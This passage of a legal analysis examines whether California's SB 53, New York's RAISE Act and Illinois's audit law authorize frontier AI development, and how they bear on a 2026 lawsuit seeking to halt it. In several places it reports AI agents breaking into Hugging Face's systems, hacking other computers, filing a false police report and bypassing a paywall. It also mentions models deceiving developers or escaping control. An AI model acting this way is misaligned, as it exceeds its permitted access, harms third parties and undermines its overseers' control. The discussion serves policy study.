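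Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Employees who work on these risks may report dangers to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and the company may not punish them for it.

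A large developer that breaks the rules on publication, reporting or honesty, or doesn't follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. SB 1047 had based its main penalty on the cost of the computing used in the training run. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could cost 10% of that amount, or $10 million for the cheapest model it covered.

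SB 53 does not forbid any model or let an official delay, stop or recall one. A company's framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", and the company makes that decision.

Much of SB 1047 survived in SB 53. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the earlier bill's safeguards as mostly a requirement that companies have a policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 requires the same. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the working group's recommendations largely matched what Newsom had vetoed, except that its report did not seriously discuss legal liability. SB 53 also dropped the ban and the Attorney General's express power to ask a court to enforce it.

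SB 53 bans the release of a dangerous model only if the developer's own framework does, and the developer can change that framework. Suppose a large developer finds in testing that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. SB 1047 would have prohibited the model's release if that risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could have gone to court to prevent it. Under SB 53, the outcome depends on what the company promised in its framework. If it promised to hold such a model back, releasing it would break the law and could bring a $1 million penalty. If it promised only to take test results into account, it may release the model and publish a summary of the result the same day. It may also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

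### Signs of permission

SB 53 opens with sixteen findings. The first two declare that California leads the world in AI and that the technology could bring advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science. Legislators evidently thought they could praise the technology this way and prohibit some of its products in the same bill, since SB 1047 began with almost the same two findings and banned the release of dangerous models.

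Finding (d), which is new, calls for "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its potential risks. SB 1047 had referred instead to recognizing the benefits while "avoiding the most severe risks", and the change suggests that legislators had become more willing to accept some risk for the benefits. But the findings don't weigh the benefits against the risks, and a legislature can endorse balancing without having done it for frontier development as a whole.

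The plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, is a better sign that California approves of AI research. A consortium is to design a cluster that advances "the development and deployment" of safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI, preferably at the University of California. If the state builds it, some researchers may gain something like what von Wright called a claim, because the state would be making their work possible. But SB 1047 also included CalCompute, the cluster depends on funding in a state budget, and it is meant to help people who can't afford the computing power that companies like OpenAI already have.

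Section 5(f) has more legal force. It voids any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 1047 had no such clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 11 September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the clause among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list include removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

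If Berkeley banned frontier training within the city for fear that a model would escape control, a developer could probably have the ban set aside. State law would then leave the company free to train, subject to its disclosure duties. This is a right in von Wright's sense, and the legislature created it knowing that the state itself would not forbid anything. But the right is narrow. A city worried about water, noise or electricity can still refuse planning permission for a data centre. A ban meant to protect jobs might also survive, since job loss is not a catastrophic risk under the statute.

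States also override cities for reasons unrelated to approval of the regulated activity. A company can follow one set of rules more easily than several hundred, and legislators who expected to regulate further might want to reserve the subject for the state. Section 5(f) would not stop California from banning frontier training next year.

An abandoned draft of SB 53 contains a more direct sign of permission than anything in the final text. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version would have required a company to publish its reasons if it released a model even though the release would pose a catastrophic risk. The drafters had anticipated the act that SB 1047 would have prohibited and chose to require an explanation instead. This looks much like toleration, von Wright's lowest degree of permission. But the clause was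 removed before the final votes, and the final text has no rule permitting or prohibiting such a release.

### Signs that the legislature decided less

Under Section 5(c), the law's savings clause, the duties in SB 53 add to those under other laws without relieving anyone of them, and they leave existing rights and remedies intact. A developer that has published every required document can therefore still be sued for negligence, and it can't defend itself by arguing that SB 53 made its conduct lawful. A California court is now considering the separate question of whether older laws forbid any part of frontier development.

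SB 1047 contained the same clause almost word for word, so Wiener's office may have carried it over as standard language. That makes it poor evidence of what legislators thought about frontier development in 2025. Its legal effect is the same either way, because the legislature expressly declined to give developers the safe harbor that would have made SB 53 look most like an authorization.

Finding (p) comes closest to a statement of what the legislature was deciding. In it, the legislature declared that it intended "to create more transparency" and that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Due care is a term from negligence law, where a court asks after an injury whether someone was careful enough. The legislature did assume that development would continue, since nobody takes care over something they have stopped doing,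 but it could have assumed this without ever deciding it.

According to finding (l), the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law, but not consistently enough. Anthropic, writing to the committee in support of the bill, likewise said that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A company that thought the law gave it permission would be unlikely to describe it that way.

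The politicians were more openly supportive of AI than the text of the statute. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom wrote that the law would establish state oversight of advanced AI, help California respond to safety incidents and increase public confidence that companies develop frontier models responsibly. He also wrote that it would empower the state "to act quickly", although it mainly lets the state receive reports and pass them on. In the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he praised regulation that protects communities while the AI industry "continues to thrive", and Wiener spoke of a responsibility to support innovation while putting guardrails in place.

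These statements clearly show that the governor and the bill's author wanted frontier development to continue. They are weaker evidence of what the legislature enacted, since members who doubted the industry could vote for a disclosure law as easily as those who admired it.

### Whether disclosure has to come first

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would make a wholly inadequate national standard. ARI argues that nothing in the law prevents a large company from publishing a framework that amounts to doing "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because the company considers them unimportant. SB 53 does not require a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already on sale.

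In September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in similar terms. They called it "very light-touch" and said it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. "Whether" suggests that a developer could comply by saying it doesn't manage them, which supports most of ARI's point. The Attorney General could argue that a page announcing the absence of any protocols isn't a framework, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A company could get around that argument by writing a few weak protocols.

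Defenders of the law usually argue that a state can't set sensible standards for risks it doesn't understand, and that the companies hold most of the information. The working group made this case before the bill was final. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer, and argued that access to developers' own risk assessments would let officials and outside experts make better policy. Newsom's veto message fits this view, since he had asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. Disclosure may also have effects before any new law passes. Transformer suggested that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care.

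This defence would be more convincing if SB 53 produced more evidence. The working group also held that transparency alone is insufficient and that someone independent must check what companies report, and ARI quotes this passage in criticizing the law. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them. The legislature also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. July's version included a loss of control that damaged property, while the final law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. So if an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in 2026, but injures nobody, its developer may not have to report it unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

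For the question of authorization, though, the content of this defence matters more than whether it succeeds. If disclosure must come before stronger rules, then the state does not yet know enough to decide which models to allow. On that account, SB 53 postponed the decision, and parts of the text support this reading. In finding (n), the legislature warns that smaller developers may one day need legislation too, and the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Companies continue to release models in the meantime, however, and if a legislature keeps postponing the decision, the delay can become hard to distinguish from consent.

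### Whose decision it was

According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The argument that the law authorizes development seems stronger in California than in Europe. Many of the legislators who voted for SB 53 had voted the year before to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so they knew what such a prohibition would look like. SB 53 passed by a large majority without one.

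But they did so because of the veto. California's legislature can override a governor with two-thirds of each house, which means 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, the number the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) gives for the vetoed bills it lists. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with three votes more than an override requires and the Assembly with six fewer. The legislature never held an override vote, and it had not overridden any governor for more than forty years. Another bill with the same ban would probably have failed too as long as Newsom held office.

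A member who had come to think the ban was a mistake would have voted for SB 53, and so would a member who still wanted the ban but accepted the bill as the most she could get. A vote for the bill therefore doesn't show that a member had stopped wanting the ban.

Newsom's veto was as legitimate a part of the process as the legislature's vote, since Californians elected him and their constitution gives the governor a share in making law. But the veto created no new rule. It left the release of dangerous models restrained only by general law, as it had been before Wiener introduced his bill. In von Wright's terms this is weak permission, and Newsom said he left things there because he wanted a better-founded law. If anyone decided that California would not prohibit such releases for the time being, it was Newsom, and the legislature's part was to agree with him on disclosure.

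Neither of them decided whether companies should train frontier models. SB 1047 exempted training from its ban, so legislators would not have voted on that question even if they had overridden Newsom's veto. Californians who blame Newsom for losing the ban could not vote him out over it, because term limits kept him off the 2026 ballot for governor.

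## New York's RAISE Act

In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on deploying dangerous frontier models, and three months later she signed its repeal. The replacement law copies most of California's SB 53 but adds a rule barring large developers from developing a frontier model in New York until they have filed a statement with the state. New York has therefore lifted a ban and set up something that looks like a licence, the two steps most likely to count as authorization.

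### The ban

The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it, and two Republicans co-sponsored it in the Senate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

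The act's definition of "deploy" covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release, but excluded training and evaluation, as SB 1047's ban in California had. Before deploying a model, a company also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The Attorney General could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could seek an injunction.

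MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the ban as covering models that the developer itself had judged too risky, but the wording was broader. It did not make the developer's opinion decisive, so the Attorney General could have tried to prove that a company was wrong to judge the risk acceptable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which compares the bill with SB 53, lists the ban under "Strict Liability", a label that is only partly accurate. The Attorney General would not have had to show that the model had hurt anyone, but would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, much as a plaintiff does in a negligence suit.

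The sponsors did not emphasize the ban. On the day the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, summarized its main provisions as safety protocols, incident reports and civil penalties. He left out the ban and said the bill "ensures AI can flourish". Bores had introduced the bill with a memo that listed four things AI companies should do, but the list did not include refraining from deploying unsafe models. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, added that item itself. A legislator who relied on the sponsors' summaries could have voted for the ban without thinking much about it.

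### How the governor got it repealed

New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature will change it. The governor negotiates the changes with the sponsor and the legislative leaders, then signs the original, and the leaders introduce a second bill containing them, known as a chapter amendment. Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with California's law or veto it. She and Bores settled on a version that used much of California's text but kept some of New York's provisions, and she signed the original bill on 19 December.

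Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A ban on "unreasonable" risk is open to that objection, since a company can't know in advance where a court would draw the line. The usual remedy for a vague term is to define it, but the replacement dropped the rule altogether.

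| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule, but large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Condition for developing a model | None | Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs |
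| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction | Expressly available | Not mentioned |
| Power to make rules | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The new law covers some risks that the 2025 bill did not. It has a lower injury threshold and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), no longer requires harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In the 2025 bill, that requirement applied when another person had used the model to cause the harm. Developers must now assess a wider range of catastrophes, but the statute no longer forbids them to deploy a model that makes one unreasonably likely.

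The Senate passed the replacement 58 to 1 on 28 January 2026, according to the transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026). It was one of seventeen bills in a row that the Senate passed without debate that afternoon. Any senator could have asked to lay the bill aside for debate, as Senator Lanza did with a bill on the Correction Law, but nobody did. Senator Walczyk cast the only vote against it. He also cast the only vote against five other bills that day, so his vote may not have been about the ban in particular. None of the thirteen senators who had put their names to the 2025 bill voted against the repeal.

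The Assembly passed the replacement on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). By then the ban seems to have been in force for about a week, because the original act was to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. The replacement moved that date to 1 January 2027 and scheduled the repeal for the same day. The week in force hardly mattered in practice, because both houses had already voted to remove the ban.

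### What the repeal decided

In *Murphy*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated lifting a ban as a clear case of authorization. New York's legislature lifted one, unlike California's or the EU's. New York's legislators also can't argue, as California's can, that the governor would have vetoed any bill containing a ban, because the ban was already law by January 2026. They could have kept it by doing nothing, and Governor Hochul could not have withdrawn her signature.

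Keeping the ban would have meant breaking an agreement, however. Hochul signed the bill because legislative leaders had promised to remove the ban, and she might otherwise have vetoed the whole bill. Even members who liked the ban had reason to honor the bargain, because governors will sign flawed bills only if they can trust the legislature to fix them later. Several other bills on that afternoon's calendar amended 2025 laws in the same way. The two votes and the two signatures are best read as parts of a single settlement that produced a disclosure law. Members still chose to repeal the ban, though the agreement explains why they did.

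The ban forbade only the deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it never covered training. If its repeal permitted anything, it permitted companies to take unreasonable risks with at least a hundred lives, and it is hard to believe that 58 senators meant to approve of that. New Jersey legalized a trade when it repealed its ban on sports betting, but New York's repeal did not, because companies could release ordinary frontier models before the ban, could have continued under it, and can do so now.

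Section 1424, the savings clause, also limits what the repeal could have permitted. It matches the clause in SB 53 and was also in the 2025 bill. Suppose a company releases a model that helps a terrorist kill 200 people in Manhattan. The victims' families could still sue the company for negligence and ask a jury whether it had taken an unreasonable risk. The company might point out that the legislature had considered and withdrawn a rule against unreasonable risks, but under section 1424 the new article does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". The repeal mainly removed the Attorney General's power under the act to go to court before anyone died.

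Developers get less protection from local regulation in New York than in California. California's SB 53 voids city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has no such clause, so if New York City banned frontier training, a developer would have to persuade a court that the state had implicitly reserved the subject for itself.

The act's findings are weak evidence of what New York's legislators thought about frontier AI, because the legislature borrowed language from California to satisfy the governor. The 2025 bill had no findings, and its replacement has ten. The first two are California's with the state's name changed, and the last repeats SB 53's words about transparency and due care.

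### A filing in the form of a licence

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) provides that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, in whole or in part, without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. This provision was not taken from California's law. Because it covers development, a large developer cannot lawfully train a frontier model in New York without filing first. An early draft of the RAISE Act would have required newcomers to write a safety protocol and send the state a copy before training their first large model, but the sponsors removed this requirement before the legislature voted.

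Read by itself, the sentence resembles a licensing law, such as one that forbids anyone to practice medicine without a licence. It differs from such a law in what the company must file and what the state may do with the filing. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more, and it may well have none. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. None of the listed items concerns what the company's models can do or how it tested them.

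The company meets the requirement by filing the statement. Section 1428 gives the office no standard for judging the statement and no power to refuse, suspend or revoke it. There is no waiting period. The office's role is like that of a clerk who registers a car without checking whether its owner can drive. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

Suppose one company trains a harmless model in Buffalo and forgets to file. It breaks the law every day until it files. A second company has filed, and then finds in testing that its new model can break into hospital networks without help. It still complies with section 1428, and its registration doesn't change, though it must follow its own safety framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment before or when it releases the model. A licensing office would worry much more about the second company.

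The penalty for failing to file also suits a register better than a licence. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, plus whatever the company owes toward the office's costs. A full year of penalties would come to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The Attorney General could perhaps seek more, since another section sets fines of $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations, when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. The savings clause also preserves the Attorney General's general power under state law to ask a court to stop a business that persistently breaks the law, though a company could remove the grounds for such an order by filing the form.

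Section 1428 creates the "backdrop of prohibition or regulation" that Justice Alito thought necessary before conduct could be called authorized. A company that files goes from violating the law to complying with it, which doesn't happen in California. But the office doesn't decide whether the company may go ahead, because it has no power to refuse. The legislature did have that power, and by writing this condition it plainly assumed that any large company willing to identify itself and pay could develop frontier models. It even arranged for those companies to fund the office. That comes closer to a general permission than anything in SB 53, though it rests on an assumption, and the state could change the terms at any time.

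The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration to large frontier developers before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can therefore file in advance without interrupting their work. Firms that have been training these models for years will be registering work that New York never asked them to stop.

### From a list of names to a power to exclude

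A register can matter even if the state can't refuse to register anyone. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues that governments can't regulate what they can't see, and that private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models. She defines registration as a requirement that a person, company or product be known to a government agency in order to take part lawfully in a jurisdiction. When she wrote, she found no such regime for AI in the United States.

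In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a registry for frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they had used, how they had tested the model, and what they knew about its abilities and dangers. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. Businesses that buy models would have to check that each one was registered, much as employers check that a worker has a right to work, and would face penalties if they didn't.

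The buyers' duty would give the state a way to exclude a model. Hadfield imagines one developer disclosing a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet looked for. The government could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and their business customers would have to stop using them. She calls this an "off-switch". She also points out that the state can punish bad practice in professions such as law and medicine by taking registration away.

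A government with such a switch would be in much the same position as the European Commission, which can withdraw models from the market. That power is weak evidence that the Commission approves of the models still on sale. Hadfield sees registration as a way to gather evidence before making decisions such as whether frontier models should exist.

New York has only part of this scheme. Its disclosure statement identifies the developer but need not describe any model. Other sections of the act fill some of that gap by requiring large developers to send the office the same confidential risk summaries that California requires. But customers have no duty to check the register and the office has no express power to remove a company from it, and Hadfield's off-switch depends on both the duty and the power.

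American pesticide law, one of Hadfield's examples of registration, shows how a register can become a licensing system. Under a 1947 federal statute, a manufacturer could register a pesticide "under protest" and sell it even if the Department of Agriculture objected. Congress ended this in 1964. Today the Environmental Protection Agency can refuse to register a pesticide that it finds too harmful, so what the law still calls registration works as a licence. New York's office would probably also need new legislation to make a similar change.

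The office has some room to act alone. Section 1429 lets it make rules to implement the act "as needed", a broad power that California did not give its own agency, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The office may consider requiring further reports, including more information after a safety incident and copies of each company's safety framework. Under Section 1428, the disclosure statement must also contain whatever information the office requires. The office could use these powers to ask for test results and known dangers, and could treat an incomplete form as not filed. That would bring New York close to the register that Hadfield proposed, apart from the off-switch.

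Turning the filing into an approval would be much harder. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, created a licence by regulation in 2015, when it began requiring virtual currency companies to hold a BitLicense. But it relied on its broad powers over finance to do so. Section 1429 covers only rules that implement the RAISE Act, and the Act sets no standard for an acceptable model. New York's highest court has also stopped an agency from making a choice of this size. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject.

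A court could even more easily reject a rule barring the deployment of unreasonably dangerous models, because the legislature adopted exactly that rule and then repealed it. The repeal did little to permit frontier development, but it would probably make it much harder for the department to forbid any part of it. Approval would have to come from a new statute or from Congress, where some proposals would require it.

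### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, an approach New York considered and abandoned. The audits begin in 2028 under SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require such audits.

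An early draft of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate published before the sponsors removed the audits, would have required a developer to hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. The auditor would have reported any violations of the act, assessed the developer's internal controls and recommended improvements. The developer would then have published a redacted copy of the report and sent it to the state. The auditor could not have stopped a release, but a bad audit could have led to a court case that kept a model off the market, because the draft contained the ban on unreasonable risk and let the Attorney General ask for an injunction.

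Without a ban, an audit has less to measure. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but the company can pass even if that framework tolerates a large risk. Financial audits of public companies are similar. An accountant's clean opinion means that the accounts fairly present the company's finances, and people don't take it as the government's consent to the business. A frontier developer with a clean audit could say that an independent expert had checked its procedures, which is worth something, but not that the public had agreed to the risk.

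Hadfield's paper suggests how to bring an audit closer to authorization. She complains of a "democratic deficit" in current AI governance, because companies and industry bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the outcomes instead, for example that a model must not make it easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. The government would license private firms to turn those outcomes into detailed requirements, and each developer would have to choose one of these firms and meet its requirements. Public officials would then have decided how much risk to allow, even if they never saw a particular model.

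Supporters of disclosure laws say states need evidence before they can set standards. A yearly independent audit can't block anything, but it should produce better evidence than a company's own summary. If the audits show that a developer's safeguards don't work, and legislators receive the reports but leave the law unchanged, those legislators will find it harder to say they never made a decision.

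## The lawsuit to halt frontier development in California

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from building more capable models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued under a general California business statute that does not mention AI. Conduct that another law clearly permits is protected from suits under this statute. The companies can therefore argue in their defence that SB 53, a frontier AI law, authorized frontier development, and a judge may have to decide whether it did.

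### The complaint and the order it seeks

Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* starts with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the company took days to notice. The plaintiffs add that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They also quote the companies' warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident.

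The plaintiffs also wrote that no industry is "granted the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products", according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). That comes close to claiming that nobody authorized frontier development.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

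- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence, which matches people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which exceeds them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking is already a crime in California, but no California statute specifically forbids building artificial general intelligence. The plaintiffs therefore need a more general law to challenge that practice.

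EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want two court orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on the day of filing. The other would stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research towards more capable ones. Existing products could stay on sale. The orders would cover training, which even the vetoed SB 1047 left out of its ban on dangerous models.

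Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November, and Dino (2026) reported neither four days later in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*.

### How a business statute could reach AI research

California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Hetzscholdt (2026) writes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that the plaintiffs rely on the words "unlawful" and "unfair".

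A practice is unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks some other law, even one the plaintiff could not enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, a private company sued shops for selling cigarettes to children. The Penal Code banned such sales but gave private parties no right to sue, and the California Supreme Court still allowed the case. A practice can also be unfair without breaking any other law, but the judge then has far less guidance in deciding what fairness requires.

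Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the statute, but they can get their money back or obtain an injunction (a court order to stop), which makes the statute useful to groups that want to end a practice. A 2004 ballot measure, however, requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that the nonprofits claim they diverted resources from planned work to address harms threatened by the companies' models. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court accepted staff time as a loss when an association had spent it responding to an insurer's policy that threatened its existing mission.

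The other law the nonprofits want to borrow is public nuisance. The California Civil Code (2007) defines a nuisance as anything "injurious to health" or any obstruction to the free use of property that interferes with comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The nonprofits follow this definition closely, since Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

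Nuisance law can apply to a product that no statute banned at the time. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades before the government banned it. The companies had known the paint was dangerous, and the nonprofits quote so many executives partly to show the same kind of knowledge.

But in the lead paint case, the harm had already happened. The break-ins described in the AI complaint have also happened, but each affected a particular organization, and a judge could respond with a narrower order, such as requiring companies to isolate their test agents. The catastrophe that would affect everyone has not happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers doubted anyone could successfully sue before such a disaster. Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence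 of safety problems but treat an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. Regulators allow aircraft and medicines that nobody fully understands if the risks can be managed.

A judge could therefore reject the nonprofits' case without considering SB 53, which matters only if their claims could otherwise proceed.

### When a permission blocks the suit

The rule comes from the California Supreme Court's *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999). L.A. Cellular sold mobile phones below cost to attract subscribers to its phone service. Shops that sold phones but could not offer service were unable to match its prices and sued. A separate statute forbade selling below cost to injure competitors, but L.A. Cellular had not broken it because its purpose was to gain subscribers.

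The company argued that its sales must therefore be lawful, but the court disagreed. As the law firm TroyGould (2018) explains, the court read the safe harbor as covering only conduct the legislature has made lawful, not all conduct it hasn't made unlawful. The court gave the example of the Penal Code's section on robbery, which doesn't make murder unlawful but doesn't make it lawful either.

This is von Wright's distinction between weak and strong permission. In California, a company sued for unfair competition can have the suit dismissed if it has a strong permission, but a court can order it to stop if it has only a weak one.

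*Lopez v. Nissan N.A. provides an example of Cel-Tech safe harbor* discusses a 2011 case in which the law gave clear permission. Drivers complained that Nissan's odometers overstated how far their cars had gone. They lost because California's rules on measuring devices treated an odometer as correct if it stayed within a set margin of error, and Nissan's did. The permission was clear because lawmakers had considered inaccurate odometers and stated how much inaccuracy to allow.

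A law can also protect conduct by barring lawsuits over it. In a passage of *Cel-Tech* reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, the court gave the example of a privilege for statements made in litigation. A plaintiff can't "plead around" such a bar by relabeling the claim as unfair competition.

### Is SB 53 a safe harbor?

Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters mentioned SB 53 in reporting on the lawsuit, which the companies had not yet answered. The arguments below are ones that each side could make.

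The judge would first look for words in SB 53 that permit one of the five practices. SB 53 sets no acceptable level of catastrophic risk, whereas California's rules set one for odometer error, and none of its provisions permits a developer to train or release a model. The closest provision is the framework requirement, which assumes that the company itself decides whether to deploy. But the company can still be liable for that decision.

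Next, the judge would check whether SB 53 forbids the suit. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalties in SB 53, but the nonprofits are asking for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. *Stop Youth Addiction* shows that the lack of a private right to sue under another law need not prevent such a suit.

The companies would do better to rely on another part of *Cel-Tech*, where the court said that judges may not override the legislature if it has "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie". An appeals court applied this passage in *Beverage v. Apple* (2024), a suit over Apple's rules on paying for app purchases. California's main antitrust statute covers agreements between businesses but does not prohibit monopolization by one company acting alone. According to the law firm Severson, the court held that the legislature's failure to change that long-standing exemption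 was enough to create a safe harbor.

On this reading of *Cel-Tech*, the companies have a serious argument. The legislature considered catastrophic risk from frontier models two years in a row, first voting for a ban and then choosing disclosure. A judge who used a general business statute to ban any further progress would be imposing a much stricter rule than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed. Courts have sometimes read a series of laws regulating a dangerous product as a decision to allow its sale, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with tobacco in 2000.

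The Apple case is a weaker precedent than it looks. Since 1979, California courts had recognized the exemption for companies acting alone, and the legislature had left that settled rule in place for decades. But no settled rule exempted frontier developers when SB 53 passed. The legislature's record also gives little reason to think it had decided that no one should be able to sue, since it had passed a ban that the governor vetoed.

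The plaintiffs' best answer is SB 53's savings clause, which leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. A legislature that wanted to rule out lawsuits would be unlikely to preserve existing ones. The California Supreme Court relied on a savings clause similarly in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Congress had required banks to disclose the terms of savings accounts, then later repealed customers' right to sue under that law. The bank argued that Congress had therefore decided against private suits. The court still let customers sue under the Unfair Competition Law, partly because Congress had left in place a clause preserving state laws.

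The companies could reply that SB 53's clause preserves the Unfair Competition Law as it was, including the safe harbor rule in *Cel-Tech*. A clause can protect existing remedies without authorizing judges to create new duties on a subject the legislature has just dealt with in detail. This reply has some force against the claim that frontier development is "unfair", because a judge deciding that claim would rely heavily on his own view of acceptable risk. It is much weaker against the nuisance claim, because the duty not to create a public nuisance is much older than SB 53 and the clause plainly preserves it.

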